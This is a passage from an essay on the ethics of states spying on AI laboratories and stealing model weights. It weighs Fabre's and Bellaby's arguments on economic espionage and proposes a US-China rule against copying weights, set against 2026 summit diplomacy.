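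At first, however, the victim knows only that someone has broken in. An intruder who can read the training data may be able to corrupt it, and one who has mapped the cooling system may be able to shut it down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank spying below any kind of sabotage on their ladder of escalation, but their proposal makes spying look more threatening. Baker's spy checks whether another state is keeping a promise, while a spy in a MAIM standoff is also choosing targets. A government that knew this would find it hard to tolerate an intruder, particularly in a laboratory that it owned and had declared vital to national security.

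### The people an act of espionage harms

The philosopher Cécile Fabre defends some economic espionage in her book *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*. She accepts that states, businesses and individuals have a right to keep their information to themselves, but thinks they can lose that right, or that others can override it, when people's fundamental rights are under threat. In one of her examples, a company that maintains a country's nuclear reactors has close ties to a hostile regime. Fabre thinks the country's leaders may spy on the company to find out whether the reactors are safe.

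Bellaby (2023), in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, replies that this example is unusually easy to defend because the spies only inform their leaders. In most known cases, he says, states have used the stolen information to give their own side an advantage at someone else's expense. The losses spread from the victim company to its workers, investors and suppliers, and then to the people who depend on them. He cites the American company EMC, which reportedly lost 700 jobs and more than $1 billion in stock value after a Chinese state-sponsored hack. Most of the people who bore those losses had done nothing to make themselves legitimate targets.

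A defender of the spying might call the bystanders it harms collateral damage. Under the doctrine of double effect, an act that foreseeably harms bystanders can be permissible if the harm is proportionate and isn't the means to the goal. Bellaby answers that in a competitive market the rival's loss is the means, since the thief's company gains by taking the rival's customers.

Bellaby and Fabre disagree much less about observing. Bellaby grants that spying to reassure leaders about critical infrastructure has a clear justification and that its harm is limited to violations of privacy. Neither discusses model weights, but their arguments seem to permit a spy to find out whether a rival's model could shut down the power grid. Bellaby's arguments would count heavily against giving that model to a company to sell.

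Ownership matters little to Fabre's argument, which depends on whether the target threatens people. The company with the reactors in her example is private, at least officially. Ownership matters more to Bellaby's argument because private companies have shareholders and customers to lose. A theft from a federal laboratory that sold nothing would do less of the economic damage he describes. He also accepts that people can waive some of their protections by joining certain professions, and staff who took security clearances to work on a government weapons program might have done so. Copying a model from such a laboratory would then be easier to defend than copying one from OpenAI. If the government nationalized OpenAI and kept selling subscriptions, most of Bellaby's objection would remain.

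But his concern for bystanders also applies to how a thief uses the weights. An intelligence service that used a stolen model to break into hospitals and banks would harm innocent people, whoever had owned the model. That is a reason to object to copying weights from governments as well as from companies.

### A rule against copying weights

States could try to turn this objection into a rule. No government seems to have proposed one, but a minimal version might read: "Neither government will copy, or knowingly help others copy, unpublished AI model weights held by the other country's government or companies, for any purpose." Unlike the 2015 understanding, this would cover theft for an army and theft by an employee with a portable drive, and a victim wouldn't have to prove that the thief meant to help a company. It would apply equally before and after nationalization. Spying that only observes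 a project would still be illegal under the victim's own laws and otherwise mostly tolerated, as it is now.

A promise not to copy the other side's model weights would be difficult to enforce. Kapp's (2007) master's thesis, *Spying for Peace*, lists lack of enforceability first among five reasons why states have never regulated peacetime espionage by treaty. Violations would be particularly hard to detect here because an intelligence service can run its copy on a classified network that outsiders never see. Each side would have to rely on its own spies to check whether the other was keeping the promise, so Baker's argument for tolerating observers applies here too.

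The other obstacle is that the United States has more to protect. Its companies have the best models and mostly keep the weights secret, while many leading Chinese developers publish theirs. The United States would give up little by promising not to steal from China, so Beijing would want something else in return. Washington could offer information. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let each other fly reconnaissance planes over their territory to build confidence about military activities. A similar agreement for AI might let each government see test results and computing use at the other's main laboratories, but not the weights. China would learn more about American intentions and have less excuse for breaking in.

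Copying was a subject of dispute around the US-China summit of September 2026. Asia Times expected intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier AI to be near the top of the agenda. *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed the American accusations of distillation among the main disputes, and China had publicly rejected them two weeks before the leaders met (Associated Press, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the AI outcomes the White House announced were a regular dialogue and a communication channel for serious incidents, and it reports nothing in them about theft.

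Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing models and a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It isn't clear whether theft came up in Shenzhen.

A ban on copying by both countries' intelligence services looks too ambitious for talks at this stage. The two governments might more easily promise to warn each other if criminals or terrorists got hold of a dangerous model's weights, since neither would gain from that. They could send such a warning through the new channel, although Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. The promise would apply equally to private and state-owned models, but it would not stop the United States and China from stealing from each other.
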